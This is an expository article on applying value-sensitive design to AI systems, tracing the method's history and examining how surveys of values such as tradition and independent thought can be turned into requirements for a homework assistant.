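# Value-sensitive design for AI: turning surveyed public values into system requirements

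## What it means to design an AI system around public values

Value-sensitive design is a family of methods for building technology that deliberately consider what people hold important in life. Batya Friedman, a researcher in human-computer interaction, and the psychologist Peter Kahn laid its foundations in the United States, and designers have since applied it to web browsers, heart implants, wind parks and care robots. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can use it to turn broad statements about what the public wants into properties that a system either has or lacks.

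Suppose a national survey finds that most people think AI should respect cultural tradition and should encourage people to think for themselves. A company wants its homework assistant to do both. A fifteen-year-old then asks for help with an essay arguing that a local custom, a yearly procession in which only men may carry the saint's statue, is unfair and ought to end. An engineer has to decide in advance how the assistant will respond to such a request. It could draft the essay as asked, draft it and add a paragraph on what the procession means to the people who keep it, or withhold the draft and ask the pupil what exactly seems unfair. Withholding the draft might encourage more independent thought, or it might only annoy a pupil with a deadline. An engineer could defend any of these designs by appealing to the values in the survey.

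Better polling alone would not remove the difficulty, because the respondents were thinking about AI in general and the engineer has to decide about one kind of request. The company can't leave the matter open either, because an assistant without instructions will still give an answer that leans one way or another.

### Origins

Accounts differ on when value-sensitive design began. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) puts its start in the 1980s. *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman and Hendry, 2019) traces the method to a 1992 paper in which Friedman and Kahn analysed human agency and responsible system design, and dates the name to 1996.

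Personal computers, the internet and the Web were then bringing computing from universities and large companies into homes and schools. Philosophers of computer ethics were clarifying ideas such as privacy, and social scientists were documenting what happened in organisations after a new system was introduced, but neither group told engineers much about what to build. Researchers on software for cooperative work and participatory designers in Scandinavia did build systems, mainly for the workplace. The Scandinavian designers, with the support of strong unions, involved workers in the design. Friedman and her colleagues wanted an approach that would work for any value and any technology. They rejected the names "value-centred" and "value-based" because either might suggest that values should dominate all of an engineer's other concerns.

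Related methods, including privacy-by-design, value-based engineering and ethics-by-design, developed in other fields. Van de Poel uses "design for values" as an umbrella term for these methods and value-sensitive design, following a 2015 handbook he edited with Jeroen van den Hoven and Pieter Vermaas. He describes them as focusing on morally important values from early in the design process until the design is finished. The term is not always used this broadly. *What is Design for Values?*, from the university institute Delft Design for Values, presents design for values as an approach developed at Delft and value-sensitive design as a related but separate one.

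### Conceptual, empirical and technical investigations

An early project on web cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer and can use to track that person, illustrates the method. Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues began it in 1999. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, reports that the team started with a conceptual investigation of what informed consent would mean online. Drawing on the Belmont Report, the American guidelines for research on human subjects, they chose five criteria. To be informed, a user must be told the likely harms and benefits and understand them. To consent, the user must act voluntarily, be competent to decide, and have a clear chance to decline, including later on.

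The team then checked five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, starting from 1995, against the criteria. The browsers had improved, but in 1999 they still accepted every cookie by default without telling new users. The researchers rebuilt part of the Mozilla browser, adding a sidebar that showed each new cookie in colour and let users click to open its controls. Their empirical tests along the way showed that people who face constant requests for consent may stop paying attention and click automatically, a problem the philosophical analysis had missed. So the team added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, to their account of consent.

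In this vocabulary, conceptual work settles who is affected, which values are at stake and what each value means. Empirical work studies the people, including any gap between what they say and what they do. Technical work evaluates an existing artefact or builds a new one. Friedman and Hendry add that a team may start with any of the three and should expect to return to each. An opinion poll belongs to the empirical work, along with interviews, observation and experiments. The company can't learn from it what "respecting" a tradition means. The assistant can help with the pupil's essay if respect means describing the procession accurately and without mockery, but not if it means refraining from criticism. The poll also won't show how the assistant already handles such requests, so somebody has to send it some to find out.

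Friedman and Hendry also describe a case similar in structure to the pupil's. Mok and Hyysalo examined whether solar panels could go on the roof of the Dipoli, a heritage building by the architects Reima and Raili Pietilä on Aalto University's campus in Finland. Preserving the building conflicted with ecological modernisation, and the university's image and the cost also mattered. The researchers drew criteria from reviews of the architecture and interviews with architects. Prototypes on the roof then showed how closely the values were connected, since the angle of the panels to the sun affected both their energy yield and the building's silhouette. The researchers arrived at the idea of "subtle visibility", a balance between keeping the roofscape and producing a substantial amount of energy. Finding that balance still takes judgement, but people can exercise it while looking at a particular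 roof.

### Who has a stake

Friedman and her colleagues adopted the word "stakeholder" in the 1990s, when designers mostly talked about users. Direct stakeholders use a system, while indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using it. In their standard example, the computerised medical record, doctors, nurses and insurers are direct stakeholders. Patients are indirect stakeholders because they usually don't use the system, though it puts their privacy at risk. The terms describe roles, so one person can hold both. A police officer who drives a patrol car with a video camera is a direct stakeholder on duty and an indirect one when a colleague's camera records her on an evening walk.

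Looking for indirect stakeholders can change what a team studies. Kahn, Friedman and colleagues tested whether a large screen with a live view of a public plaza would benefit office workers as much as a window. Early on, they realised that people crossing the plaza were being shown on the screen without knowing it, so they added a survey of 750 passers-by and 30 long interviews about privacy.

The pupil is a direct stakeholder in the homework assistant, and the families who keep the procession are indirect ones, though the pupil may well belong to such a family. Nearly anybody has some stake in how children learn to argue, so the list of indirect stakeholders could grow almost without limit. Friedman and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, giving priority to indirect stakeholders whom the system affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. A national poll is better suited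 to the large groups, since only two or three of every thousand respondents might come from the procession families, or none.

### Why the design matters at all

Designing an AI system around public values is worthwhile because a technology's design makes some uses easier than others, though people still decide how to use it. Friedman and colleagues reject both the view that technology is neutral and everything depends on its users, and the view that designers fix an object's values for good. A screwdriver is good for turning screws, works as a pry bar, and makes a poor ladle. An online calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail makes it easy for colleagues to hold one another to account and hard for any of them to keep something private.

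Albrechtslund, a critic of the approach, argues that use, not design, determines which values a technology realises. Van de Poel accepts that this is partly true but replies that design choices still determine which actions are open to users. The cookie case supports Van de Poel's reply. Users in 1999 could decline cookies, but those who changed nothing accepted them all. Likewise, a pupil can ask the assistant to go beyond its first answer, but one who is short of time may hand in something very close to it.

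### Values, norms and requirements

Four terms mark the distance between a poll result and a working system.

| Term | Meaning | Example for the homework assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Something people hold to be important in life, or have reason to hold important, in general terms | Independent thought |
| Norm | What respecting or promoting a value demands in a given context | In school essays, leave the judgement to the pupil |
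| Design requirement | A property the system must have, in a form that someone can check | If the pupil has taken no position yet, the first reply gives arguments for at least two and picks none |
| Governance requirement | A duty on the organisation that builds or runs the system | Each year the company has teachers and people who keep local customs review a sample of replies |

The phrase "or have reason to hold important" is included because people can care about things that nobody should build into a system. Van de Poel's example is treating others differently because of their race. So even when a poll finds that people hold a value, whether a system should follow it is a separate question.

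A tester can send the assistant two hundred essay requests and count how many replies meet the design requirement in the table, but can't test "encourage independent thought" this way. Somebody has to choose the checkable requirement, though, and another engineer could choose a different one for the same value. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, guidance from a European project on digital technology in farming, gives an example for the value of autonomy. It turns a norm against steering users' decisions into a requirement to show them the rival options with the pros and cons of each, and describes this step as translation rather than deduction.

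Governance requirements address problems that no property of the software can. Designers cannot foresee everything people will do with a new product, so Van de Poel calls for monitoring after release. He gives the example of energy-efficient appliances, which people end up running more because they cost less to run. A homework assistant that always asks good questions might drive pupils to a rival that asks none, and the company would find out only by monitoring how pupils respond.

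### Where a requirement takes hold in a language model

An engineer can often meet a requirement in a conventional program by writing it into the code. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, has no equivalent line of code to edit. Its developer first trains it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, from which it picks up grammar, facts and common attitudes. A laboratory that trains on different data may therefore get different outputs (Frazier, 2026, *Interpreting Claude's Constitution*). Next, people, or other models standing in for them, compare the model's answers, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely, so the raters' own tastes also influence the model. Many developers also write down how the model should behave in a model specification or constitution, such as Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* or OpenAI's Model Spec.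 They can train the model towards this document and grade it against the document, but training only changes how likely the model is to give one reply rather than another.

A written rule describes how a language model is meant to behave, but the model may not follow it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists several causes. Training may lag behind the rule's latest wording or accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with it, and training can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new case.

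Much of a model specification describes default behaviour, which is what the model does when neither the user nor the company deploying it has asked for anything else. The choice of default already favours some values. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan, and counts it as a violation if the model first presses the user to justify the venture ethically. Applied to the pupil's essay, the same approach would have the assistant help with the criticism without lecturing the pupil about tradition. Many people would approve of that, though some of those who told the pollsters that AI should respect tradition might not.

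Some requirements can be met outside the model. OpenAI notes that users interact with a whole product, including custom instructions, stored memories and monitoring. A company that makes a homework assistant could give teachers a setting that makes the assistant ask questions before it drafts, without changing the model's default behavior.

### From the poll to the product

Researchers were connecting value-sensitive design to AI before chatbots became common. In *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, Liao and Muller (2019) described two methods developers had used: encoding values by hand as rules, and having the machine learn them from human choices. They worried that either method could leave out the people a particular system would affect. They asked volunteers to finish a story in which new parents order a robot nanny and have to choose its personality,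 skin colour and gender, so that these choices would reveal the volunteers' values. Developers of current models still use both methods, writing specifications and training on human feedback, and the same concern applies.

The homework company first needs to find out what the respondents meant. Psychologists can measure how much weight a person gives to tradition relative to self-direction, which are distinct values in Shalom Schwartz's theory. But someone who ranks tradition high in general may still want a fifteen-year-old to get honest help with a critical essay, so the company also needs evidence about situations like this one. It can then write norms and requirements. Some of these will conflict, and the company will have to choose a design that gives up part of one value or find a design that avoids the conflict.

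The company then has to turn the result into a rule for the model, and may consult the public again about the wording. Training and testing follow. Slingerland, Ongena and van Steenbergen, in *Developing Public Values Based AI Systems Using Value Sensitive Design*, ask how to implement public values in public-sector AI and how to validate them. A company that has implemented the values still has to validate them. At every stage, someone needs the authority to decide, and the people affected need some way to get a decision reopened. The last stage in Northeastern University's *VSD in Practice*, an outline of the method, is to monitor and respond. For the homework company, that means reading what the assistant wrote for real pupils about customs, and being ready to change the requirement if the replies look wrong.

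## How surveys measure tradition and independent thought

Psychologists often measure how much people care about tradition or independent thought with questionnaires based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. In this theory, a value is a belief about what is worth pursuing that applies across situations and guides how people judge actions and events. Each person ranks some values above others. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz distinguishes ten values and holds that people in all cultures recognise them.

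### Ten values in a circle

The table lists the ten values in their order around a circle, so the last value is next to the first. The descriptions condense those of GESIS, a German social science institute that documents survey questionnaires.

| Value | What a person who holds it pursues | Part of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independence in thinking and acting | Openness to change |
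| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social rules | Conservation |
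| Tradition | Respect for and commitment to the customs of one's culture, family or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and concern for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

Neighbouring values are compatible because one action can often serve both. In the homework assistant's example, the boy serves both tradition and conformity when he helps carry the saint's statue because his grandfather did. Values on opposite sides conflict because an action that serves one tends to get in the way of the other. Tradition and self-direction lie on opposite sides, so the boy can't easily keep the procession exactly as it was and also try his own idea of how the village should honour its saint.

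This opposition is a tendency in people's motives rather than a logical necessity, since someone can think hard about a custom and decide to keep it. GESIS estimated the correlations between values among 2,958 Germans who answered the European Social Survey in 2012. On a scale where 1 means that two values always rise together and -1 that one always falls as the other rises, tradition and conformity correlated at 0.92, and self-direction and stimulation at 0.70. Tradition and self-direction correlated at only -0.10, which is hard to tell from zero. The real opposition is probably somewhat stronger, because these figures use raw ratings, and people who rate everything highly push all the correlations up. Even so, Germans who cared about tradition were not much less likely than others to care about independence. If most people in a poll ask AI to serve both values, that need not mean they are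 confused.

### The portraits

The European Social Survey is an academic survey that has run every two years since 2002. In its first eleven rounds, interviewers measured the ten values by describing 21 people and asking how similar each was to the respondent. The six possible answers ran from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Respondents did not have to rate abstract words such as "self-direction".

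Female respondents heard two portraits of a woman for each value, except universalism, which had three. Men heard the same portraits with "he". The first portrait for tradition was of a woman to whom tradition is important and who tries to follow "the customs handed down by her religion or her family". The second was of someone humble and modest who tries not to draw attention to herself. The first portrait for self-direction said that "thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her" and that she likes to do things in her own original way. The second was of someone who makes her own decisions and likes not to depend on others.

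Half of a person's tradition score therefore measured modesty. Someone devoted to a custom who also liked attention would score lower than that devotion warranted. The self-direction portraits covered originality and freedom of action but not the habit of forming one's own views, which is probably what a teacher means by independent thought.

A new version of the scale fixes both faults. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer et al., 2025) describes the 20 shorter portraits that the European Social Survey adopted from Round 12 (2025–26), as it moved from interviews to self-completed questionnaires. Tradition now has one portrait, "It is important to this person to follow traditions", with a note that these might be cultural, family or religious. Humility is now a separate value. The portrait for independent thought reads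 "It is important to this person to develop their own opinions", and the instructions to translators explain that "develop" means building the opinions up independently. The German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household study, also used the new scale in 2025.

Because of the change, researchers can't directly compare scores from the old scale with scores from the new one. Sommer and colleagues expected the relative importance of the values to stay much the same, but they had no data to check this when they wrote.

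They had also tested the new portraits in interviews with 21 people in Arabic, German and Russian. Most understood the portraits as intended. Some Ukrainian refugees, however, asked whether they should answer as the people they were before the war or as they were now, and one comment was that traditions did not matter at the moment because "we live in a foreign culture". The team added the word "now" to the introduction. This tells respondents which answer to give, but it also means a low tradition score may come from someone who no longer lives among people who share her customs and wishes she did.

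### From ratings to priorities

People use rating scales differently. Some call nearly every portrait "like me" and others hardly any, so a high rating for tradition may only show that the respondent is generous with high ratings. Schwartz's scoring corrects for this. The researcher first reverses the answers, so that 6 stands for "very much like me", and averages the portraits that belong to each value. She then subtracts the respondent's mean over all the portraits:

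$$\text{centred score} = \text{mean rating for the value} - \text{mean rating over all portraits}$$

Suppose one respondent rates tradition at 5 and her overall mean is 5.2, so her centred score for tradition is -0.2. Another rates tradition at only 4, but his overall mean is 3.4, so his centred score is +0.6. He gives tradition the higher priority, although a pollster who asked about tradition alone would have ranked her above him.

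GESIS recommends centred scores for comparing the priorities of people or groups, arguing that attitudes and behaviour depend on how important opposing values are relative to each other. Most values researchers centre in this way or use a related correction. Borg and Bardi point out that centring discards a person's mean rating, which may carry meaning of its own, for instance about how she likes to present herself. Centring also hides the difference between someone who cares a great deal about all ten values and someone who cares little about any. For the homework company, centred scores are suitable when a design has to favour either tradition or independent thought, but they are less useful for deciding whether either value matters enough to spend money on.

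The average person's ranking of values looks surprisingly similar across countries, whether or not the scores are centred. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries, as well as schoolteachers and students from more than 50. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism ranked highest almost everywhere, while power, tradition and stimulation ranked lowest. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), which draws on findings from 82 countries, reports the same similarity between groups but substantial differences between individuals.

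Raw answers to the 2012 European Social Survey fit this order. Across 29 countries, the portrait of a person who thinks everyone should have equal treatment and opportunities averaged 4.97 out of 6, the portrait of a person who makes her own decisions averaged 4.83, and the portrait of a person who wants to be rich averaged 3.10.

Most people can call tradition important while most also rank it below independent thought. A company that reads only the first result might give the two values equal weight in its assistant, and one that reads only the ranking might drop tradition. The second mistake would do the most harm to the minority who put tradition first, which probably includes the families who keep the procession.

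### Comparing countries

Schwartz built a separate theory for comparing societies, because patterns among individuals may not hold among national averages. It has three dimensions, each with two opposing poles, which *Schwartz Value Theory* (2015) describes as forming their own circle. One dimension runs from embeddedness to autonomy. In an embedded culture, people find meaning largely through their group and its shared way of life, and they are wary of anything that might upset the traditional order. In a culture of intellectual autonomy, people expect one another to follow their own ideas, and they value curiosity, creativity and broad-mindedness. This contrast resembles the one between tradition and self-direction, but it describes what a society's institutions and typical members expect, so the company can't infer from a country's position what a particular family there thinks.

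The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used data from the World Values Survey, which began in 1981, to place countries on an axis from traditional to secular-rational values. A country is closer to the traditional end if many of its people say that God is very important in their lives, that abortion is never justifiable, that they are very proud of their nationality, and that more respect for authority would be a good thing. None of these answers is about keeping customs, so an atheist who carries a religious statue every year out of love for his village could still score as highly secular.

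The axis also includes a question about raising children. Interviewers show a list of eleven qualities, including good manners, imagination and hard work, and ask people to choose up to five that are especially important for children to learn at home. Researchers then compute an index that counts independence and determination in one direction and obedience and religious faith in the other. Of all the standard questions, this one is the most relevant to the homework assistant because it is about what adults want for children rather than for themselves. A parent can choose both independence and religious faith, which then cancel out in the index.

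*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Wave 7 of the World Values Survey, which surveyed about 95,000 people from 2017 to 2022, as the most recent. The fieldwork ended in the year ChatGPT came out, so the data can provide background on people's values but not their opinions about chatbots. Two earlier waves included ten shortened portraits from Schwartz, but Wave 7 left them out, so Zhang and colleagues had to translate answers to other questions into his ten values.

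The researchers then sorted the respondents into five types. The largest, 37.1% of respondents, scored high on stimulation and self-direction. Countries differed mainly in how many people of each type they had. The types depend on the researchers' translation, and another team might define them differently. Still, the result is a reason not to give an AI system one setting per country.

### Rating lists of AI values

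People with the same general values may want different things from AI. Someone who values having her own opinions may want an assistant that challenges them, or one that follows instructions without comment. Several teams have therefore asked people about AI directly.

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, adapted the Schwartz Value Survey rather than the portrait questionnaire. The survey is one of four questionnaires presented in Schwartz's *A Repository of Schwartz Value Instruments*, and in it people rate named values, each with a short explanation. Jakesch and colleagues kept this format but replaced the values with twelve, mostly from published guidelines on AI ethics, including safety, privacy, fairness and accountability. The closest to self-direction was autonomy, which they explained as not reducing people's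 agency. None of the twelve corresponded to tradition.

The team recruited 743 members of the general public (matched to the United States census), 755 crowdworkers (who do small online tasks such as labelling data for AI developers) and 175 AI practitioners. After removing those who failed more than one attention check, they analysed answers from 516, 607 and 140 people respectively. Respondents first picked the five values they thought most important for AI. Among the general public, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. The crowdworkers largely agreed, though fewer of them picked accountability. The practitioners picked safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often.

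Asking respondents to pick five values from twelve has much the same effect as Schwartz's subtraction, because someone who likes all twelve can still pick only five. This result is therefore more reliable than the same study's finding that practitioners rated most of the values as less important than the public did, since some of that gap could come from how the two groups use a rating scale.

The practitioners were not a random sample either, since 156 of the 175 answered an open call on Twitter. They were also twice as likely as the public to call themselves liberal (52% against 26%). The team estimates that this explains about 27% of the difference over fairness. The study is still a reason for the homework company not to let its engineers guess what the public wants.

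Respondents also had to say which of two values developers should favour when they conflict. All three groups put safety ahead of autonomy. The public split almost evenly between performance and fairness. Across the three groups, more people favoured performance in a medical system and fairness in a bank's system.

In late 2025, a finding circulated that people want AI to be accurate and safe more than they want it to shape values. It comes from two surveys conducted in March 2024. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,756 people in the United States and 1,800 in Germany to rate how important four features were to them when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). The centred figures in the table were calculated by subtracting each country's mean across the four features, as Schwartz does with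 portrait ratings.

| Feature | US, rating | US, centred | Germany, rating | Germany, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | 6.02 | +0.58 | 5.14 | +0.24 |
| Preventing harmful content | 5.65 | +0.21 | 5.29 | +0.39 |
| Reducing bias | 5.54 | +0.10 | 4.75 | -0.15 |
| Encouraging positive social values | 4.55 | -0.89 | 4.43 | -0.47 |

Value-shaping was rated lowest in both countries, but its mean was above the midpoint of 4, so people were lukewarm about it rather than opposed. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that Americans rated the other three features higher than Germans did, with no significant difference on value-shaping. In the centred figures, value-shaping is therefore a lower priority for Americans than for Germans. The baseline for centring is only four features, so the exact sizes of these figures mean little.

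The bigger difficulty is the wording. Respondents rated an AI that aims to "highlight and encourage positive societal values" without being told which values those were. A churchgoer and a reformer could both answer 6 and want opposite things. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had in mind AI output that offers a vision of a more inclusive society, which is very different from respect for custom. It is also unclear whether respondents would count independent thought as one of these values. An assistant that questions a pupil before drafting her essay is promoting a value, but some respondents might simply consider it a good tutor. The company can't treat the result as support for or opposition to either of its two aims.

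### Asking in people's own words

A survey that gives people a list of values can only measure the values on that list. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) avoided this limitation by analysing free text from PRISM, a dataset published in 2024. For PRISM, 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries imagined instructing a language model and described in two to five sentences how it should always behave. One researcher read all the answers and marked which values each person asked for or rejected. A second coder independently marked a tenth of the answers, and the two agreed moderately well (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

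Nearly half of the respondents (49%) asked for truthfulness. Friendly helpfulness followed at 23%, then usefulness and politeness at 22% each. People meant different things by truth. Some wanted claims with reliable sources, some wanted all sides of a question, and some wanted facts that others would find offensive.

Creativity or curiosity came up in 9% of answers. What people rejected is a better sign of interest in independent thought. Some 18% did not want AI to push a position or influence its users, mainly because they thought people should make their own decisions or because they disliked bias. The coding doesn't separate these two reasons, so the share who were defending their own judgement must be smaller than 18%.

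Tradition hardly appears in the results, but this is weak evidence of how much people value it. The coding scheme, derived from Schwartz's theory through an existing list of AI values, had no category for respecting tradition. Its nearest categories were being devout, with five requests, and honouring elders, with one. The coder filed a request for the AI to respect all cultures under diversity, and a request for answers in line with the writer's religious views under customisation. The question also invited people to describe an assistant's personality, and few would think of local customs when doing so.

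Many respondents attached conditions to their wishes, such as "unless explicitly requested by the user". They were in effect distinguishing default behaviour from what a user may ask for, and a rating from 1 to 7 can't record that distinction. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) found a related wish in a smaller survey of 109 people about system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer or deploying company gives a model and usually hides from users. Respondents overwhelmingly wanted to know about these instructions, and they cared most about privacy and freedom from bias. If teachers can set the homework assistant to ask questions first, pupils will probably want to be told.

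### Asking about culture

For *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026), van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, most of them at Google, surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries between September 2024 and January 2025. From a list of 19 parts of identity, respondents chose the three they thought most important to culture. "Religion or tradition" was the most common choice, at 48%, and ranged from 32% in Italy and South Korea to 68% in Indonesia and 71% in Cameroon. This doesn't measure tradition in Schwartz's sense, because the option combined tradition with religion, and a person can think that both define her culture without following either.

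The survey also asked whether any aspects of the respondent's culture should never be represented in generative AI tools. Van Liemt and colleagues call these aspects "redlines". The share of respondents who said yes ranged from 23% in Mexico to 43% in Cameroon. Their examples included prayers in Nigeria, ancestral libations in Cameroon, and slavery in the United States. Respondents in every country named religious objects, symbols and practices. One Brazilian said samba and Carnival should not appear in a commercial form, out of their context.

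van Liemt and colleagues see a significant global consensus in these answers, but the numbers look more like a split. "No" was more common than "yes" in eight of the 13 countries, the two tied in India, and between 21% and 36% of people in each country were unsure.

The samples are also a reason for caution. More than half of the American respondents were under 25 and none of the Nigerians was over 34, although the team describes the samples as nationally representative. Only 56 respondents were from Cameroon. The team weighted the data to match the population, but weighting can't make up for the absence of older Nigerians, and older people may well feel differently about sacred customs.

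A minority of a third is still large enough to matter to a developer. The team proposes, among other things, making a model more likely to refuse culturally sensitive requests where people are more sensitive about them. In the homework assistant, that could stop a pupil from getting help with an essay on her own village's procession. The respondents were thinking about AI depicting their culture, often in invented images, and nobody asked them whether a member of the culture should get help in criticising it.

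Culture also affects how much initiative people want an AI system to have. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, started from a distinction in cultural psychology. People with an independent model of the self see themselves as separate individuals who act on their surroundings, while people with an interdependent model see themselves as connected to others and their surroundings. In a pilot study, respondents chose among pictures with arrows of different sizes between a person and the environment. Chinese respondents were more likely than European Americans or African Americans to want the environment to influence the person.

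The main study had 127 European American, 105 African American and 116 Chinese respondents. Each read about one of six imagined AI systems, such as one for education or home management, and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was to have control over the AI and to feel connected with it. European Americans averaged 4.21 for control and 2.61 for connection, African Americans 4.08 and 3.13, and Chinese respondents 3.72 and 3.81. When asked to choose between an AI with autonomy and one with little, 28% of European Americans, 48% of African Americans and 76% of Chinese respondents chose the one with autonomy.

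A European American parent may therefore think independent thought requires an assistant that stays in the background, while a Chinese parent may not see an assistant that speaks up as a threat to it. But the samples are small, and the Chinese respondents were mostly men and on average nine years younger than the European Americans. Ge and colleagues also pooled the six systems, so their averages don't show what people want from educational AI in particular. Every group also rated control well above the middle of the scale.

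None of these teams asked the same people to weigh tradition against independent thought as aims for an AI system. The homework company could do this in one short questionnaire with two parts. The new portraits would measure each respondent's own priorities, and a choice between two sample replies to the pupil would show what the respondent wants from the assistant. The second part is similar to the method OpenAI used in its survey on the Model Spec. The company needs both parts because people's scores on a values questionnaire are only weakly linked to their judgements of concrete cases.

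## What survey answers do and do not say about particular situations

To find out how far people's general values carry over into cases like the pupil's essay, researchers need questionnaire scores and judgements of concrete cases from the same people. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), Yao, Hwang and colleagues from Microsoft Research Asia and several universities collected both kinds of data in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Their dataset is called Re3Culture.

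### Linking a questionnaire to cases

The team says the dataset covers more than 700 people. Its tables list 924 who filled in the questionnaires, but the average of 12.7 answers per person to the questions about concrete situations implies that only about 500 people answered them. Local survey firms recruited people with a long-standing tie to the culture and aimed for a spread of ages, genders, regions and ethnic groups. Everyone had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models.

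Participants first completed Schwartz's 21 portraits and a second questionnaire based on Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture. Each then chose a topic, such as family, education or law, and looked for a question on it that scored at least 4 out of 5 for importance in their culture, distinctiveness and plausibility. Many of the questions came from real conversations with chatbots. One was whether to accept a classmate's exam notes if you might not be able to return the favour.

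For each question, the participant chose the relevant values from a short list, added any that were missing, and ranked them. She then wrote an answer that followed her ranking, and she named responses to avoid. She did this twice, once for what her community expects and once for herself. This produced 6,402 situated answers to 4,219 questions.

### How well a profile predicts a choice

Yao and colleagues tested whether a person's questionnaire profile correctly ordered the values she used in a concrete case. To see how the scoring works in the homework example, suppose a participant's centred scores are +0.9 for self-direction, +0.4 for universalism and -0.5 for tradition. Asked about the pupil's essay, she ranks "treating everyone fairly and equally" first, "honoring and preserving traditions" second and "respecting people's choices about their own life" third. A language model assigns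 these to universalism, tradition and self-direction, respectively. The top-ranked value gets a weight of 2 and the others get 1.

The profile correctly puts universalism above tradition but wrongly puts self-direction above universalism, so it gets one of two comparisons right. The scoring skips the comparison between tradition and self-direction because both have a weight of 1. But she did rank one above the other, and that is the pair the company most wants to know about.

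Across the whole dataset, profiles correctly predicted about 53% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. The gap is small but probably real. When the team used another participant's profile instead, accuracy was lower when the two people's profiles were less similar. Still, knowing that a parent generally ranks tradition above self-direction would barely help the company guess which of the two she would put first for the pupil.

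The test also can't show whether people who score low on tradition tend not to choose traditional values in the first place, because it compares only values that the participant chose. If so, the 53% figure understates how informative the questionnaire is.

### How much of the gap is noise

Some of the weakness could come from the measurements, because language models carried out many of the steps between a participant's judgement and the final score. GPT-5.2 filtered the candidate questions. To make the lists of values, the team had several models play members of 22 cultures, grouped the values in their answers into 396 clusters, and had GPT-5.2 name each cluster. Participants could add their own values, but models had largely written the list they started from.

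GPT-5.4 then assigned each chosen value to exactly one of Schwartz's ten values. The assignment is easy for "honoring and preserving traditions". But the most common cluster, "maintaining social harmony and stability", could go under either security or conformity, and "protecting people's dignity and saving face" doesn't fit any of the ten well. If an assignment is wrong, the test compares the wrong pair of values. Yao and colleagues report an accuracy score of 0.82 out of 1 for the model that filtered questions, but none for this step.

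The participants' rankings may be noisy too. In a separate test, a language model judged whether each written answer fitted the values its author had ranked. It found that 95.3% did, but only 34.9% clearly reflected the order. When the team swapped the top two values, these figures fell to 84.5% and 12.5%. So the order carries information, but most answers didn't make clear which value had come first, and some participants may have had no firm order in mind.

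The questionnaire has only two portraits for most values. Researchers often measure the reliability of such a scale with Cronbach's alpha, which is near 1 when the items agree closely and near 0 when they have little in common. *The Relation Between Human Values and Perceived Situation Characteristics in Everyday Life* reports alphas for the 21-portrait version from 0.43 for tradition to 0.77 for stimulation. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders*, which used a German version, reports 0.60 for tradition and conformity combined. Tradition's alpha is low partly because one of its two portraits is about modesty.

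A rough calculation shows how much noise could hide. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and neither value is ahead on average, the share of correct orderings depends on the correlation *r* between the questionnaire and the situated ranking:

$$\text{share correct} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

A share of 53% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. Dividing this correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives the correlation expected with perfect measurements.

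| Reliability of the questionnaire | Reliability of the situated ranking | Share correct without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 53% |
| 0.43 | 1 | 55% |
| 0.43 | 0.43 | 57% |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 66% |

The true figure could reach 75% only if both reliabilities were about 0.13, which would make the measurements almost useless. Noise therefore probably makes the link between general values and concrete judgements look weaker than it is, but it is unlikely to be obscuring a strong link.

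The link can also be expected to be weak even with perfect measurements, because the portraits cover what matters to a person in her own life, while many of the situated questions are about what other people should do. A woman who likes to make her own decisions can, without contradicting herself, put public safety first when asked how to deal with misinformation. The researchers also kept only questions on which reasonable people might rank values differently, so their cases are harder to predict than the average request to a chatbot.

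### Priorities change with the topic

The averages by topic are a second reason not to infer people's priorities in a particular situation from their general value profile. Yao and colleagues scaled the weights in each answer to add up to 1, then averaged each value's share across participants and countries. Conformity had a larger share than self-direction in questions about law, rights and social justice (0.201 to 0.153), but a smaller share in questions about personal life choices (0.115 to 0.361).

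The menus may account for some of this. A question about changing careers probably offers more values about freedom than a question about obeying the law, and participants can more easily pick a value that is on the list. But the share for self-direction more than doubled, and a difference that large probably reflects a real change in what people care about.

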